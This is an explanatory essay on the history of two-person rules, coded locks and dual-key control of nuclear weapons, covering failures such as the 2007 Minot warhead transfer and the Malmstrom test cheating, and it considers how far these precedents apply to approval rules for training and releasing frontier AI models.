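# Two-person rules and multi-key nuclear authorization as a precedent for AI release decisions

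## Why nuclear weapons came to need more than one approval

A two-person rule, or two-person concept, requires at least two authorized people to be present for a critical task, each able to detect a wrong act by the other. The United States and other nuclear-armed states apply such rules to their nuclear weapons. They have also added other safeguards with a similar aim, including locks that open only with a code from higher authority, keys that two allied governments hold separately, and launch procedures in which several crews must act together. All of these can be called multi-key authorization. More recently, researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) governance have cited the practice as a precedent for decisions about training or releasing very capable AI systems.

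Rules requiring more than one approval came late. Fred Iklé, an analyst at RAND, then an Air Force think tank, recalled that US nuclear weapons had no safety locks until 1957, and that a single airman with access to one could have set it off. The blog post Isegoria's *Nuclear Explosion* (2005) reproduces the passage. Iklé recommended that two people always have charge of the critical controls and that weapons and missiles carry coded locks. Wellerstein (2018), in *Ikle (RAND), “On the Risk of an Accidental or Unauthorized Nuclear Detonation”*, dates the RAND memorandum to October 1958 and describes it as a key document in the history of nuclear safety. Iklé recalled that General Curtis LeMay of the Air Force then pushed all of the advice through, but the coded locks were adopted more slowly and only in part. Frankel (1990), in *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles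 through Postlaunch Destruction*, puts the first locks on US weapons overseas in the 1960s, when the country already had 20,000 weapons. Thirty years later, thousands of weapons on naval vessels still had none.

### The always/never demand

The delay stems partly from what governments require of these weapons. According to *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the Department of Defense's handbook on nuclear matters, a US nuclear weapon must always detonate on its target when the president authorizes it, and must never detonate otherwise. Insiders call this the always/never rule.

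The Air Force uses "positive control" for the ability to launch when the president orders it, whatever stands in the way, and "nuclear surety" for the ability to prevent a launch that the president has not ordered. Wiese's *The myth of the big red button*, an article for an Air Force missile wing, takes both definitions from an officer who trains launch crews. The Department of Defense, however, uses "surety" for safety, security and control together, and notes that the nuclear community has no agreed definition of the term.

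Making a nuclear weapon safer can make it less capable. In the 1980s, weapons designers wanted to use a less sensitive explosive in the W-88, a warhead for the Trident submarine missile, to make an accident less likely to scatter plutonium or detonate the warhead. But the safer explosive was heavier and would have reduced the missile's range or the number of warheads it could carry, so the Navy overruled the designers (Burr, 2014, *Newly Released Sandia Labs Film Presents Story of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Safety Effort*).

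Measures that guard against a surprise attack can raise the risk of mistaken use. For example, a president who fears losing contact with the forces can give commanders permission in advance to use nuclear weapons in stated circumstances. This predelegation makes retaliation more certain, but it also increases the number of people who could start a nuclear war by mistake. The political scientist Arceneaux argues that states that delegate early in a crisis endanger strategic stability. Scott Sagan wrote that the US commands had been "asked to do the impossible", in a passage that appears in the blog post *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*.

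Some measures help prevent unauthorized launches and also help ensure that authorized ones go ahead. A Minuteman missile, the land-based US intercontinental missile, normally needs launch signals from two separate crews. Wiese explains that this arrangement stops one crew from launching on its own and lets other crews override a crew that tries to block an authorized launch.

Accounts differ on which half has had priority in practice. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, told Burr that control of the most destructive US forces had for decades leaned "much more strongly toward always". He noted, among other evidence, that Minuteman missiles had no locking codes until 1977. According to a commentary from the Arms Control Association, however, the Air Force now requires safeguards in its nuclear software that make a launch far easier to inhibit than to enable. Both claims can be true,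 because Blair's complaint was largely about forces under pressure to fire quickly, while the commentary concerns the obstacles to an unauthorized launch.

### Key-holders and thresholds

Suppose a bank vault has two locks. The manager has one key, the head cashier has the other, and the door opens only when both keys are turned. The manager and the cashier are both key-holders, meaning people or bodies whose approval is needed for an act to go ahead. The approval threshold is the number of approvals required out of the number of key-holders, or k of n. For this vault, it is two of two.

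The arrangement can fail by allowing an act it should block, such as a theft (a false approval), or by blocking an act it should allow, such as opening the door on payday when the cashier is ill (a false refusal). Requiring a second key makes false approvals rarer and false refusals more common.

The bank could give a third key to the deputy manager and still require only two keys to open the door. Staff could then open it when one keyholder was absent, but three pairs of employees could rob the bank together, where before only one pair could.

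Changing the approval threshold or the number of key-holders trades false approvals, which in nuclear terms break the "never", against false refusals, which break the "always". How good the trade is depends on what kind of wrong act the designers expect.

### Four dangers

Discussions of nuclear risk often fail to distinguish between four dangers: accident, unauthorized use by an insider, an authorized order based on false information, and an unwise authorized order. A second key helps more with some of these than with others.

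In 1980, at a Titan II missile silo near Damascus, Arkansas, a maintenance worker dropped a tool that punctured the missile's fuel tank. The eventual explosion threw a 9-megaton warhead a thousand feet into the air. *Mad Fiction* (Blair, 2014), a review of Eric Schlosser's history *Command and Control*, describes this accident and cites a document Schlosser obtained that lists at least 1,200 US nuclear weapons involved in incidents from 1950 through 1968. Requiring a second approval does little to prevent accidents of this sort, because they happen without anyone seeking approval.

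Here the protection has to come mostly from engineering. The Department of Defense requires that, before a weapon receives its enabling and arming signals, the probability of a premature nuclear detonation not exceed one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, or one in a million in a credible accident. To meet such limits, designers put two independent "stronglinks" in each modern firing system, which are switches that open the path to detonation only when they receive a particular signal. A person must enter one of the signals, and the other often comes from sensors that recognize the weapon's expected flight path. If a flaw disables one stronglink, the other still protects the weapon. Two-key systems follow the same reasoning, and in both cases the second safeguard adds little if it can fail for the same reason as the first.

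The department's two-person rule requires each member of a pair to be able to detect incorrect acts as well as unauthorized ones, so one may catch the other's honest mistake during routine handling such as maintenance.

A second key is best suited to preventing unauthorized use by an insider. Under the Department of Defense's current instruction, *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024), deliberate unauthorized use includes theft and any nuclear detonation that the president has not authorized. An officer who wants to fire without orders cannot do it alone if the equipment needs a second person, but the protection weakens if the second person agrees. Blair told Burr that two Minuteman crew members could once have composed a valid launch order for the entire strategic missile force. The two-person rule therefore depends on screening as well as numbers, and the military checks the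 reliability of everyone with access to the weapons.

False information can lead key-holders to approve a launch even when all of them are acting honestly. During the Cold War both superpowers adopted launch on warning, a policy of firing when satellites and radars indicate incoming missiles, before any of them lands. Blair notes that the warning systems produced many serious false alarms. If two officers rely on the same wrong report, the second officer's approval adds almost no protection. This is called a common-cause error, because one fault misleads several key-holders at once. An extra key-holder helps only if they have separate information, or enough time and authority to question the report.

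The US Navy made a change of this kind after a Pentagon investigation in the 1990s found that outsiders could have taken over a radio transmitter used to send launch orders to submarines. According to Blair, the Navy revised its procedures so that submarine crews would not immediately carry out a launch order that arrived without any prior sign of a crisis. The Air Force did not extend the change to Minuteman crews. Submarines are hidden, so they can delay a launch with less risk, but the enemy knows where the Minuteman silos are, and the Air Force judged that a delay during a surprise attack might allow the missiles to be destroyed before launch.

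An order can also be unwise even when it is genuine and based on correct facts. *What Do We Want from the Nuclear Command and Control System?* (Davis, 2019) lists "ill-informed or unwise employment" of nuclear weapons separately from accidents, as something that modernization of the US system should do more to avoid. A second key can stop an unwise order only if its holder has the right to disagree with the decision itself.

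The official US standards address only the first two dangers. The Department of Defense has four surety standards, which cover weapons in accidents, deliberate arming or launch, inadvertent arming or launch, and unauthorized access. The standard on deliberate launch makes an exception for emergency war orders and for direction by competent authority, so a president who ordered a strike because of a false alarm would breach none of the four. In *DOD Reissues Nuclear Weapons Systems Surety Program Standards*, the department's announcement of revisions to account for digital threats, a senior official said that the standards had not changed in substance since 1960.

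Even within that boundary, the department defines "prevent" in the standards as minimizing the possibility of an event, and says the word does not imply absolute assurance.

### Acting, unlocking and deciding

"More than one key" can mean that several people must act, that several codes are needed to unlock something, or that several people must decide. A system can require any one of these without the others.

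The Minuteman III combines an external code with a two-person rule. The code comes from outside the launch centre and enables the missile, which one officer compares to cocking a pistol. Both members of a crew must then turn their keys and switches together to send what the Air Force calls a launch vote. In the usual case Wiese describes, a launch requires votes from two crews, so at least four people must act.

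None of the four has the job of judging whether the war is a good idea. The Air Force's personnel reliability programme screens out people who might launch without an order, as well as people who would be less likely to turn their keys when ordered to. In this sense "vote" is misleading, because the crews confirm and carry out a decision that one person makes. Knight-Boyle explains in *All the King's Weapons*, a report for the Federation of American Scientists, that only the president can order the use of US nuclear weapons, a power called sole authority.

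A permissive action link (PAL) is a coded lock that keeps a nuclear weapon from being armed until someone enters a code from higher authority. Frankel describes PALs as separating possession of a weapon from permission to use it, which is useful because soldiers, allies or thieves may hold a weapon without having any right to fire it. A single person could still hold the code or enter it alone, so a PAL is a different protection from requiring two people at the controls, even where the military uses both.

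### Acts that nobody can take back

The harm from a false approval depends on whether anyone can correct it. An act is irreversible if the people who took it cannot later undo it or stop its effects. A nuclear launch is a standard example. *Nuclear Use Authority*, a page from the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, notes that nobody can recall or abort a nuclear-armed missile after launch.

Physics only partly explains this. The military routinely fits test missiles with explosives so that a safety officer can destroy one that goes off course. Frankel proposed a similar system for armed missiles, triggered by a secret 32-bit code. There are about four billion such codes, so if the receiver accepted only 100 attempts, an enemy trying to disable a US missile would have about a one in 43 million chance of guessing the right one.

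The Strategic Air Command, which ran the US bombers and land-based missiles, refused to put a destruct mechanism on operational missiles. According to Schlosser, quoted in Amida's *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight*, the command feared the Soviets might find a way to use the mechanism against every missile in flight. A device meant to stop a mistakenly approved launch would have created a new way to block a legitimate one. The command preferred launches that nobody could reverse, so all control had to be exercised before launch.

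People have compared some decisions about AI with such acts because a trained model is easy to copy. The comparison usually concerns a frontier model, meaning an AI model among the most capable at its time. Training produces a large set of numbers, the model's parameters or "weights", and anyone who has them and suitable computers can run the model. How far a developer can go back depends on the step it has taken:

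- After training, the developer can delete the model or keep it locked away, unless someone has already stolen a copy.
- After deployment on its own servers, it can withdraw the service, but it cannot undo what users have already done with it.
- After an open-weight release, in which it publishes the parameters, it cannot recall the copies.

Of these steps, open-weight release is the most like a launch and training the least, but researchers have drawn the nuclear comparison most directly for training. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that data, algorithms and trained models are hard to control because they are so easy to share, whereas the specialized chips that training requires are physical objects and come from few suppliers. Control over the chips can take effect before there is a model to copy. The paper raises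 the possibility of requiring several parties to approve the riskiest training runs, citing PALs as precedent. It calls the idea speculative and says it may be justified only in extreme scenarios.

The precedent does not quite match the proposal. Sastry and colleagues describe PALs as systems that require several authorized people to unlock a weapon, but the Department of Defense defines a PAL as a device that blocks arming or launch until it receives the right code, with no minimum number of people. More importantly, Sastry and colleagues envisage digital "votes" and "vetoes" over whether a training run should happen at all, which would increase the number of people who decide. The United States has increased the number of people needed to carry out an order to use nuclear weapons, and requires codes to unlock the weapons, but has left the decision to use them with the president.

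Despite the mismatch, requiring several approvals might still be a sensible answer to the unilateralist's curse, in which many actors can each take a step alone and the most optimistic one decides for all of them. But anyone who cites nuclear practice as a precedent has to specify which part they mean and which of the four dangers it reduced. What did multi-key authorization achieve, where did it fail, and how much of it transfers to decisions about AI models?

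## The two-person concept and how crews broke it

The US Air Force applies the two-person concept to any operation with a nuclear weapon or with certain components it designates. Its *Safety Rules for the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile System* (2023) requires both people to be able to detect incorrect or unauthorized acts and to understand the task's safety and security requirements. A 1996 Department of Defense manual has almost the same wording.

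The Air Force now states a more modest aim for the rule. The U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013) described the two-person concept as a way to make sure that a lone individual cannot perform an incorrect or unauthorized act. The instruction that replaced it (U.S. Air Force, 2020) describes the purpose as minimizing and detecting opportunities for such an act, a description that fits the record better.

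### Who counts as the second person

Each member of a two-person team must hold a reliability certification, know the task's surety requirements, be able to detect a wrong act promptly, have completed nuclear surety training, and be assigned to that particular task.

The two-person rule requires people who can recognize a wrong step, not just people who are in the room. An electrician without the certification who has to repair a light near a weapon, for example, may enter only with a full two-person team as escort, and the escorts must be able to notice if he does something he shouldn't. An observer who can't tell a correct step from sabotage may remember afterwards that someone touched the weapon but won't know to stop it, and so is in effect a key-holder who approves everything.

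The Air Force also restricts who may work together. Two people who have only interim certification cannot form a team, and a guard who controls the entrance to a protected area cannot pair up with someone working inside it. Each partner must understand the task thoroughly, but the Department of Defense bars anyone with access to Sigma 14, a category of secrets about the vulnerability of weapons to deliberate unauthorized detonation, from any two-person team that might have access to a weapon.

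These rules apply in areas called no-lone zones, where at least two authorized people must be present during any task. Units mark the zones at the inner entry point and put no signs outside. A breach occurs when a lone individual has had the chance to tamper with a weapon or critical component, and personnel must report it. A team member who briefly steps out of sight has not broken the rules if he could not have reached either one. When more than two people are working in a zone, one of them may use a lavatory inside it alone, as long as it gives no access to the weapon.

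Commanders can depart from the rule in an emergency that immediately threatens people's safety or a weapon's security. A war plan exercise does not count as an emergency.

Locks and seals back up the human observers. *Missile Combat Crew Selection and Training*, an account of life in a Minuteman launch centre, describes a small red box that holds the launch keys and the documents for checking whether an order is genuine. Each new crew secures the box with two combination locks of its own, so neither officer can open it alone. At each changeover, crews also inspect the seals on the launch panels for signs of tampering.

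### Screening the key-holders

The two-person rule depends on screening, which the US military has carried out since the early 1960s through the Personnel Reliability Program. According to GAO's *Nuclear Personnel Reliability Program* (1992), a review by the US Congress's auditors, candidates go through a security investigation, a medical screening that can include a psychological evaluation, and an interview with the official who decides whether to certify them.

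Evaluation continues for as long as a person holds the job. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015) makes the commander solely accountable for judging whether someone is fit for duty. A certifying official can suspend a member, for example during a course of medication, without starting permanent removal. Decertification revokes the person's status, although the military can restore it if the reason for removal no longer applies. ClearanceJobs' *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) Explained* (2025) lists mandatory grounds for decertification, including drug trafficking, a severe substance use disorder and the loss of a security clearance. A certifying official's loss of confidence in the person is also enough.

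The programme relies heavily on people reporting their own problems, so the military tries not to punish them for it. Temporary decertification is not supposed to count against a missile officer, and GAO notes that even permanent removal is separate from any disciplinary measure.

Abrams (1991), in *Human Reliability and Safety in the Handling of Nuclear Weapons*, compiled the Pentagon's annual figures from 1975 to 1990:

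| Year | People in the programme | Decertified that year | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 119,625 | 5,128 | 4.3% |
| 1980 | 114,028 | 5,327 | 4.7% |
| 1985 | 101,598 | 3,293 | 3.2% |
| 1990 | 66,510 | 1,900 | 2.9% |

Over the sixteen years, the military decertified about 66,000 people, roughly as many as were in the programme in 1990. Drug abuse accounted for 30 percent of the removals, more than any other cause. Abrams attributes the falling rate mainly to the drug testing and "zero tolerance" policy that the military introduced in 1981.

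The 1990 figure doesn't support Abrams's further conclusion that at least 1,900 unstable people were serving in the nuclear forces at any one time. It counts people the programme removed, some of them for negligence or a poor attitude, and doesn't show how many unfit people the programme missed.

Events at the Bangor submarine base in Washington State show more about what screening can miss. Between January 1989 and January 1990, three men who were serving or had served there committed murders, and a young marine killed himself on guard duty. All four had been certified, and according to Abrams, recent reviews had found nothing that might have disqualified them.

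Their colleagues sometimes knew more. One of the killers drank heavily, carried an unauthorized handgun and talked about having no problem killing anyone. GAO reports that his peers knew this but it never reached the programme's supervisors. The marine had talked about suicide, and his fellow servicemen had not reported it because he was always "joking around". A Pentagon official told the auditors that peer reports rarely alerted supervisors to problems, and the directive then in force did not require them.

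The department's current manual requires members to report any behaviour, by themselves or others in the programme, that may affect reliability. Getting people to report is harder than requiring it. The two-person rule has the same weakness, because it works only if one colleague is willing to challenge another, often someone he likes and will work with again next week.

### Breaches at the missile bases

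Missile crews broke the rule routinely for years. Blair (2015), in a rebuttal of the Air Force's account of its safeguards, writes that officers had been sleeping on alert "all along", although the rule required two qualified people to watch each other. According to Blair, the Air Force tolerated this and many other shortcuts. It authorized the naps in 1977, after moving the code that enables the missiles out of the launch centre.

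Two officers must still be on duty, but one of them may now sleep. The Air Force's missile safety rules list seven conditions under which both must stay awake. For example, both must be awake if the container of authentication documents is unlocked, if the integrity of a seal is in doubt, or if the launch centre's blast door is not secured. In most cases both must also be awake when a visitor is present.

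In October 2013 the Associated Press reported that the Air Force had disciplined crews over two incidents that year in which the blast door stood open while one officer slept. The incidents happened at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota and Malmstrom in Montana. Officials told the AP that other crews had done the same without being noticed. Doing both at once left the crews without either of their usual protections against intruders. An officer is allowed to sleep because the locked door keeps intruders out, and the door is allowed to be open because two alert officers can watch who comes in.

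A scandal at Malmstrom the following year raised doubts about whether crews had the knowledge that the two-person concept depends on. In January 2014 the Air Force announced that launch officers there had shared answers to a monthly proficiency test, or had known about the cheating and kept quiet. By the end of the month it had implicated 92 officers, about half of the base's launch officers. In March it removed nine commanders. Air Force leaders insisted that the crews could do their jobs, and blamed a culture in which officers felt they needed perfect scores although the pass mark was 90 percent.

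They may have been right about the crews' competence, but the tests could no longer prove it. This kind of cheating is also particularly bad for a system of paired checks. Two officers who have forgotten different procedures can correct each other, but if both copied the same answer, they may not know the same procedure, and neither will notice the other's mistake.

Blair cites a list, released under the Freedom of Information Act, of nearly 1,500 reportable incidents involving Air Force nuclear weapons from 2009 to 2013, or about 300 a year. The list is a poor measure of how often people broke the two-person rule, because it covers everything from mechanical failures in handling equipment to violations of the safety rules, some of them intentional. A unit that reports every faulty part will also look worse on it than one that hides its mistakes.

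Dumas (2001), in *Why Mistakes Happen Even When the Stakes Are High*, blames much of the unreliability in nuclear forces on the work itself. Guarding weapons and sitting in missile silos are boring, and boredom dulls attention. Routine helps people do the right thing without thinking, but it also makes them slow to notice when something has changed. A lapse usually has no consequences, because nothing is happening. But nobody knows in advance when attention will matter, so even a brief lapse has to be taken seriously.

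### Six warheads from Minot to Barksdale

In August 2007 the Air Force lost track of six nuclear warheads for about 36 hours. Air Force investigators and a Defense Science Board task force reconstructed what had happened, and the task force published its *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* in 2008.

The Air Force was retiring a type of cruise missile and flying the missiles from Minot to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana. On 29 August a crew was due to move twelve of them, mounted six each on two racks called pylons. All twelve should have carried dummy warheads. Planners had changed which pylons were to go, but the storage workers used an informal schedule that had not been updated. One of the pylons they selected still carried six live warheads.

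Several checks should have caught the mistake:

- **In the storage bunker**, airmen had to examine the payload of every missile. They failed to examine all of them.
- **Before towing the pylons away**, the transport crew had to verify what was on them. It hooked them up without doing so.
- **At the munitions control centre**, staff had to confirm the pylons' status before clearing them for the aircraft. They cleared them without checking.
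- **Before take-off**, the B-52's radar navigator had to inspect the missiles under both wings. He looked only under the right wing, where the warheads were dummies.

The loaded bomber stood at Minot overnight without the guards that nuclear weapons require. On the morning of 30 August it flew to Barksdale, in Louisiana, and stood there for about another nine hours. That evening a member of the team that came to unload it noticed some of the missiles looked different, and a supervisor confirmed that the warheads were real. Sixty-five airmen later lost their reliability certification.

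More than two people had handled the missiles or their paperwork at Minot, and most of them held the right certification. But the two-person concept protects a nuclear weapon only if people know they are handling one. Once the storage workers had treated the live pylon as a dummy, nobody further along had an obvious reason to apply nuclear procedures, and each group seems to have trusted that the one before it had checked. The Defense Science Board task force also criticized storing nuclear and non-nuclear missiles together, which made the original mix-up possible. People at another base finally discovered the error when they looked at the missiles afresh.

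### Can another guard make things worse?

Scott Sagan had described this sort of failure three years earlier in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004). He argued that hiring more guards can make nuclear facilities less secure, for three main reasons.

An added safeguard can fail from the same cause as the existing ones, or introduce a new fault. If one corrupt guard is enough to let intruders in, enlarging the guard force raises the chance that it contains one. People can also share a mistaken belief. Dumas gives the example of the US cruiser *Vincennes*, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner with nearly 300 people on board in 1988. The crew expected an attack. They thought the climbing aircraft was descending, and they overlooked the flight in an airline schedule that clearly listed it.

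Sagan's second reason is that people make less effort when they believe someone else is also checking. He calls this social shirking, and the skipped inspections at Minot are a good example. His third is overcompensation, in which an organization responds to a new safeguard by taking more risk. The legal nap is a mild example. The Air Force added a technical barrier against unauthorized launch, then used part of the added safety to run the force with fewer crews. Blair, a critic of the Air Force on these questions, still regards the barrier as a real improvement, so overcompensation can reduce a safeguard's benefit without eliminating it.

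The political scientist Martin Landau defended redundancy in 1969, arguing that overlapping units can make an organization more reliable than any of its parts, just as a car with two separate braking circuits can stop when one fails. Later researchers found support for this on US aircraft carriers, where crews do dangerous work every day with few serious accidents. Many people watch each landing, and even a junior sailor who sees a danger can halt operations. Defenders of redundancy see shirking and shared faults as reasons to design the second check properly and train people for it, rather than remove it.

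The two sides disagree more about how often each mechanism dominates than about the mechanisms themselves. Carrier deck crews have an advantage over missile crews because they practice constantly and find out quickly when something has gone wrong. Launch officers may go a whole career without facing the event they are there to prevent, so neither they nor their commanders get much feedback on whether the second person is paying attention. Dumas writes that groups sometimes behave "even less reliably than individuals".

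Sagan's argument is stronger against a fiftieth guard than against a second one. When one person is in charge of a weapon, a single traitor or breakdown can be enough to cause a disaster. Adding a competent partner removes that danger, even if the partner is often bored. Each further person removes less risk, while the opportunities for shirking and betrayal keep growing. The Air Force's rules reflect something like this view. They require at least two people for any operation with a weapon, but they also tell units to keep the number to the minimum the operation needs.

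### The cockpit rule

Airlines have tried a two-person rule under different conditions. In March 2015 the co-pilot of Germanwings Flight 9525 waited until the captain had gone to the toilet, locked the cockpit door and deliberately crashed the aircraft in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. Within days, many regulators and airlines adopted a rule, already in force in the United States, that two crew members must be in the cockpit at all times. When a pilot left, a flight attendant usually took his place.

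Under the nuclear definition, most flight attendants would not count as a second person, because they could not reliably tell a wrong control input from a right one. But a flight attendant in the cockpit of Flight 9525 could still have opened the door for the captain, who was locked out and trying to get back in. An unqualified observer can therefore be useful if the job is simple enough and whoever writes the rule knows exactly what the observer should do.

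However, the rule's drawbacks affected every flight, while the crime it guarded against was extremely rare. European regulators relaxed it in 2016, and German airlines, including Germanwings, dropped it in 2017 after concluding that it did not make flying safer. Critics, including German pilots, pointed out that swapping places kept the armoured door open longer, and at times a hijacker could anticipate. The rule also brought more people into the cockpit, and airlines had not screened flight attendants as thoroughly as pilots. Sagan had raised the same objection to extra guards at nuclear sites.

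The cockpit door was an earlier case of one safeguard creating the need for another. Airlines reinforced their cockpit doors after the September 2001 attacks to keep hijackers out, and on Flight 9525 the door kept out the only person who could have saved the aircraft. The United States has kept its two-person rule. Crashes of this kind are so rare that neither country's safety record is likely to show which made the better choice.

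## Keys shared between allies and coded locks on the weapons

The two officers in a missile crew serve in the same air force and answer to the same commanders. In the late 1950s the United States also began to share control of some nuclear weapons with allied governments, which had their own voters and concerns. Under these dual-key arrangements, each government controlled something the other needed to use the weapon. The approval threshold was two of two, so either government could refuse.

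### Thor, Jupiter and Bomarc

Between 1959 and 1963 Britain hosted sixty American Thor missiles, each with a range of 1,500 miles and a 1.44-megaton warhead. Royal Air Force crews operated the missiles, and American officers kept control of the warheads. According to Twigge and Scott's *The Other Other Missiles of October* (2000), launch orders would have come separately from the US Strategic Air Command and the British Air Ministry. An officer from each country would then have turned his own key at the missile. The British key started the launch sequence and the American key armed the warhead, so neither officer could launch an armed missile alone.

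The British government wanted the arrangement partly for show. The Labour opposition was criticizing the government over American nuclear operations in Britain, and during the negotiations British officials asked for a paragraph that would "at least appear to give the UK some physical control".

In practice the British veto was probably stronger than the American one. Only one American took part in each launch, so Twigge and Scott think it virtually inconceivable that the Americans could have fired a Thor against British wishes. They are less sure that a British crew could not have armed one alone. In 1960 an RAF launch officer accidentally armed a missile by leaning on the American keyway, and the US Air Force and the manufacturer then fixed the fault on every Thor. Another launch officer recalled that inventing ways around the dual key was "a game we all played", apparently to find weaknesses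 rather than to exploit them.

The original plan provided a second safeguard by storing the warheads away from the missiles and bringing the two together only in a crisis. Getting a Thor ready would then have taken 57 hours if its warhead was at the Lakenheath air base, or 24 hours if it was at one of the main missile bases. With the warhead already fitted, it took 15 minutes. British intelligence expected no more than 24 hours' warning of a heavy Soviet attack, and in May 1960 the decision was made to fit the warheads permanently. Christian Herter, the US secretary of state, was told that under this arrangement "the only real control is possession of one of the firing keys". Britain also held a key, so it could claim custody on the same grounds.

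The Jupiter missiles, thirty in Italy and fifteen in Turkey, came under NATO's supreme commander in Europe rather than under a bilateral agreement like Britain's. An American custodian held one key and an officer of the allied missile unit held the other. American custody "hung by the thin thread" of one key, according to the Department of Defense's *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978). Canada accepted a similar arrangement for its Bomarc anti-aircraft missiles, which carried American nuclear warheads from the end of 1963 until 1972. Canadians operated the missiles, an American detachment was in charge of the warheads, and a launch required both the Canadians and the Americans.

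The United States even divided control in this way at home. In the late 1960s the National Guard, whose units belong to the states, manned more than half of the country's active air defence sites. Its members were not employees of the Department of Defense and could not legally have custody of the nuclear warheads on their Nike Hercules missiles. So at each site a federal detachment controlled access to the plug that armed the warhead.

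Allies without a key had to rely on promises. The United States had agreed that any emergency use of its bases in Britain would be "a matter for joint decision by the two Governments", taking account of the situation at the time. The US and UK governments' *Procedures for the Committing to the Attack of Nuclear Retaliatory Forces* (1958) restates this agreement, and later prime ministers and presidents renewed the procedures, according to the study *A matter of joint decision*. The British also held a key to the Thor missiles, but they had only the promise for the American bombers on British airfields. NATO's Athens guidelines of 1962 offered the other allies only consultation before nuclear use, if time and circumstances permitted. A promise with that condition is weakest in a surprise attack, when leaders may have only minutes, whereas a two-key missile requires both keys however little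 time there is.

### What the visitors found in 1960

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 barred foreign governments from possessing American nuclear weapons. Officials maintained that weapons assigned to allied forces remained in US "custody", a word that does not appear in the Act. NATO's military headquarters took "custody" to mean that anyone without authorization would have to use force to get at a weapon, though according to the Department of Defense history, nobody specified how much force.

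In 1958 the department assured Congress that it would keep nuclear components separate from the aircraft and missiles meant to carry them. In January 1960, however, NATO's supreme commander decided to place allied strike forces on quick reaction alert, with complete nuclear weapons already on board. The procedures took effect that July. The department did not tell the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw nuclear matters for Congress.

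A subcommittee toured weapons sites from Britain to Turkey in November and December 1960. Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist at Columbia University, reproduces an account of the trip in his history of permissive action links (PALs). An aircraft loaded with working nuclear weapons stood on a runway in Germany or Turkey (the details are hazy) with a foreign pilot in the cockpit. The only evidence of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. Asked what he would do if the pilot suddenly took off, the sentry said he would shoot the pilot, and Harold Agnew, a weapons scientist advising the committee, told him to shoot the bomb instead.

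The sentry may have satisfied the headquarters' definition of custody, since the pilot would have had to get past an armed man. But his veto was very weak, because he had seconds to act and was alone on an airfield that the pilot's government ran.

Chet Holifield, who led the tour, described his worries to General Lyman Lemnitzer at a closed session of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1962), shortly before Lemnitzer took over NATO's forces. Holifield said the United States had "just a token custody". He feared espionage and sabotage in countries with unstable governments, and the seizure of weapons in "a Colonel's Revolt". Gunmen had recently come within inches of killing the French president, Charles de Gaulle, and Holifield was unsure who might govern France after him. A second key gives little protection against a mutiny, because mutineers would have no reason to respect the American's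 refusal.

Agnew suggested an electronic lock, with Americans holding the master control. The subcommittee recommended one for every US nuclear weapon in NATO Europe, and its report reached the White House soon after John F. Kennedy took office. The National Security Archive recounts that Kennedy wondered whether control of the weapons "actually conformed to law". He halted further deliveries for allied forces until plans for the locks were under way.

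### Wiesner's options and Kennedy's choice

Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, set out the options in May 1962. His memorandum accompanies the president's decision, National Security Action Memorandum 160 (NSAM 160), in the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962). Wiesner listed four things that a lock might be for, in rising order of technical difficulty:

- stopping a deranged individual from setting off a weapon;
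- meeting the legal and political requirements of American control;
- preventing unauthorized use by American or allied forces during high tension or combat;
- making a weapon useless to an organized group or foreign power that seized it by force.

He believed that existing safeguards already partly met the first aim. The last could not be achieved until engineers could make a weapon destroy itself when somebody tried to bypass the lock. He left the legal question out of his review. He expected the available equipment to provide "probably decisive" protection against deranged individuals and to deter troops who might be tempted to fire without orders.

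The equipment was fairly crude. Bombs and longer-range missiles would get an electromechanical lock that kept the weapon inoperable until someone entered a preset number. For some bombs that were hard to convert, Wiesner proposed an interim mechanical combination lock over the socket for the arming plug. Crews would keep the plugs for these bombs, and for short-range missiles and artillery shells, in safes that could destroy their contents. He had no solution for the Davy Crockett, a nuclear weapon so small and so likely to be near the front line that no available lock suited it.

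The Atomic Energy Commission costed five programmes, each covering more weapons than the one before:

| Alternative | Weapons covered | Total cost | Expected completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Jupiters in Italy and Turkey, and bombs for allied aircraft on quick reaction alert | $2.9 million | June 1963 |
| II | All weapons for allied NATO forces, except British systems based in Britain | $8.1 million | October 1963 |
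| III | All weapons for allied NATO forces | $10.2 million | December 1963 |
| IV | As III, plus weapons for US forces committed to NATO, except those on US systems based in Britain | $15.2 million | March 1964 |
| V | As IV, plus weapons for US forces in Britain and for carrier aircraft in European waters | $23.4 million | August 1964 |

Kennedy chose the fifth. He also ordered urgent research into more advanced devices.

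Bellovin's claim that the original motive for PALs was not the fear of rogue American officers is true of the congressional visitors, who were thinking about allies. But alternatives IV and V put locks on weapons in American hands, and Wiesner's third aim covered misuse by "our own or allied military forces". Officials in the White House and the State and Defense Departments also argued for uniform rules on diplomatic grounds, because allies might resent locks that applied only to them.

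The members of Congress who had asked for the locks thought Kennedy had gone too far. Holifield told Lemnitzer that fitting locks to weapons on American ships might cause an unnecessary delay. Lemnitzer agreed and said that communications would be tenuous in a nuclear war, so US forces might be unable to use their weapons if an explosion destroyed the headquarters that held the codes. He warned that "we can be disarmed in effect" by a device that engineers had hurried through. The fear was reasonable in 1962, because the committee had recently found one base relying on commercial and local telephone lines to reach the supreme commander in Paris.

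Wiesner answered the objection about delay by noting that any level of command could hold the combination, including the American custodian standing next to the weapon. If circumstances demanded it, commanders could release the combination to the custodian and return to "the state of readiness and control that exists today". This also means that a government can lock every weapon it owns without changing who can use them, if it gives the custodians the combinations.

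### What the locks do

The Department of State's 1975 paper *Control Systems and Combination Locks* describes permissive action links (PALs) as supplements to administrative controls. Guards and orders remain in place, but a person who gets past them still needs the code to arm the weapon.

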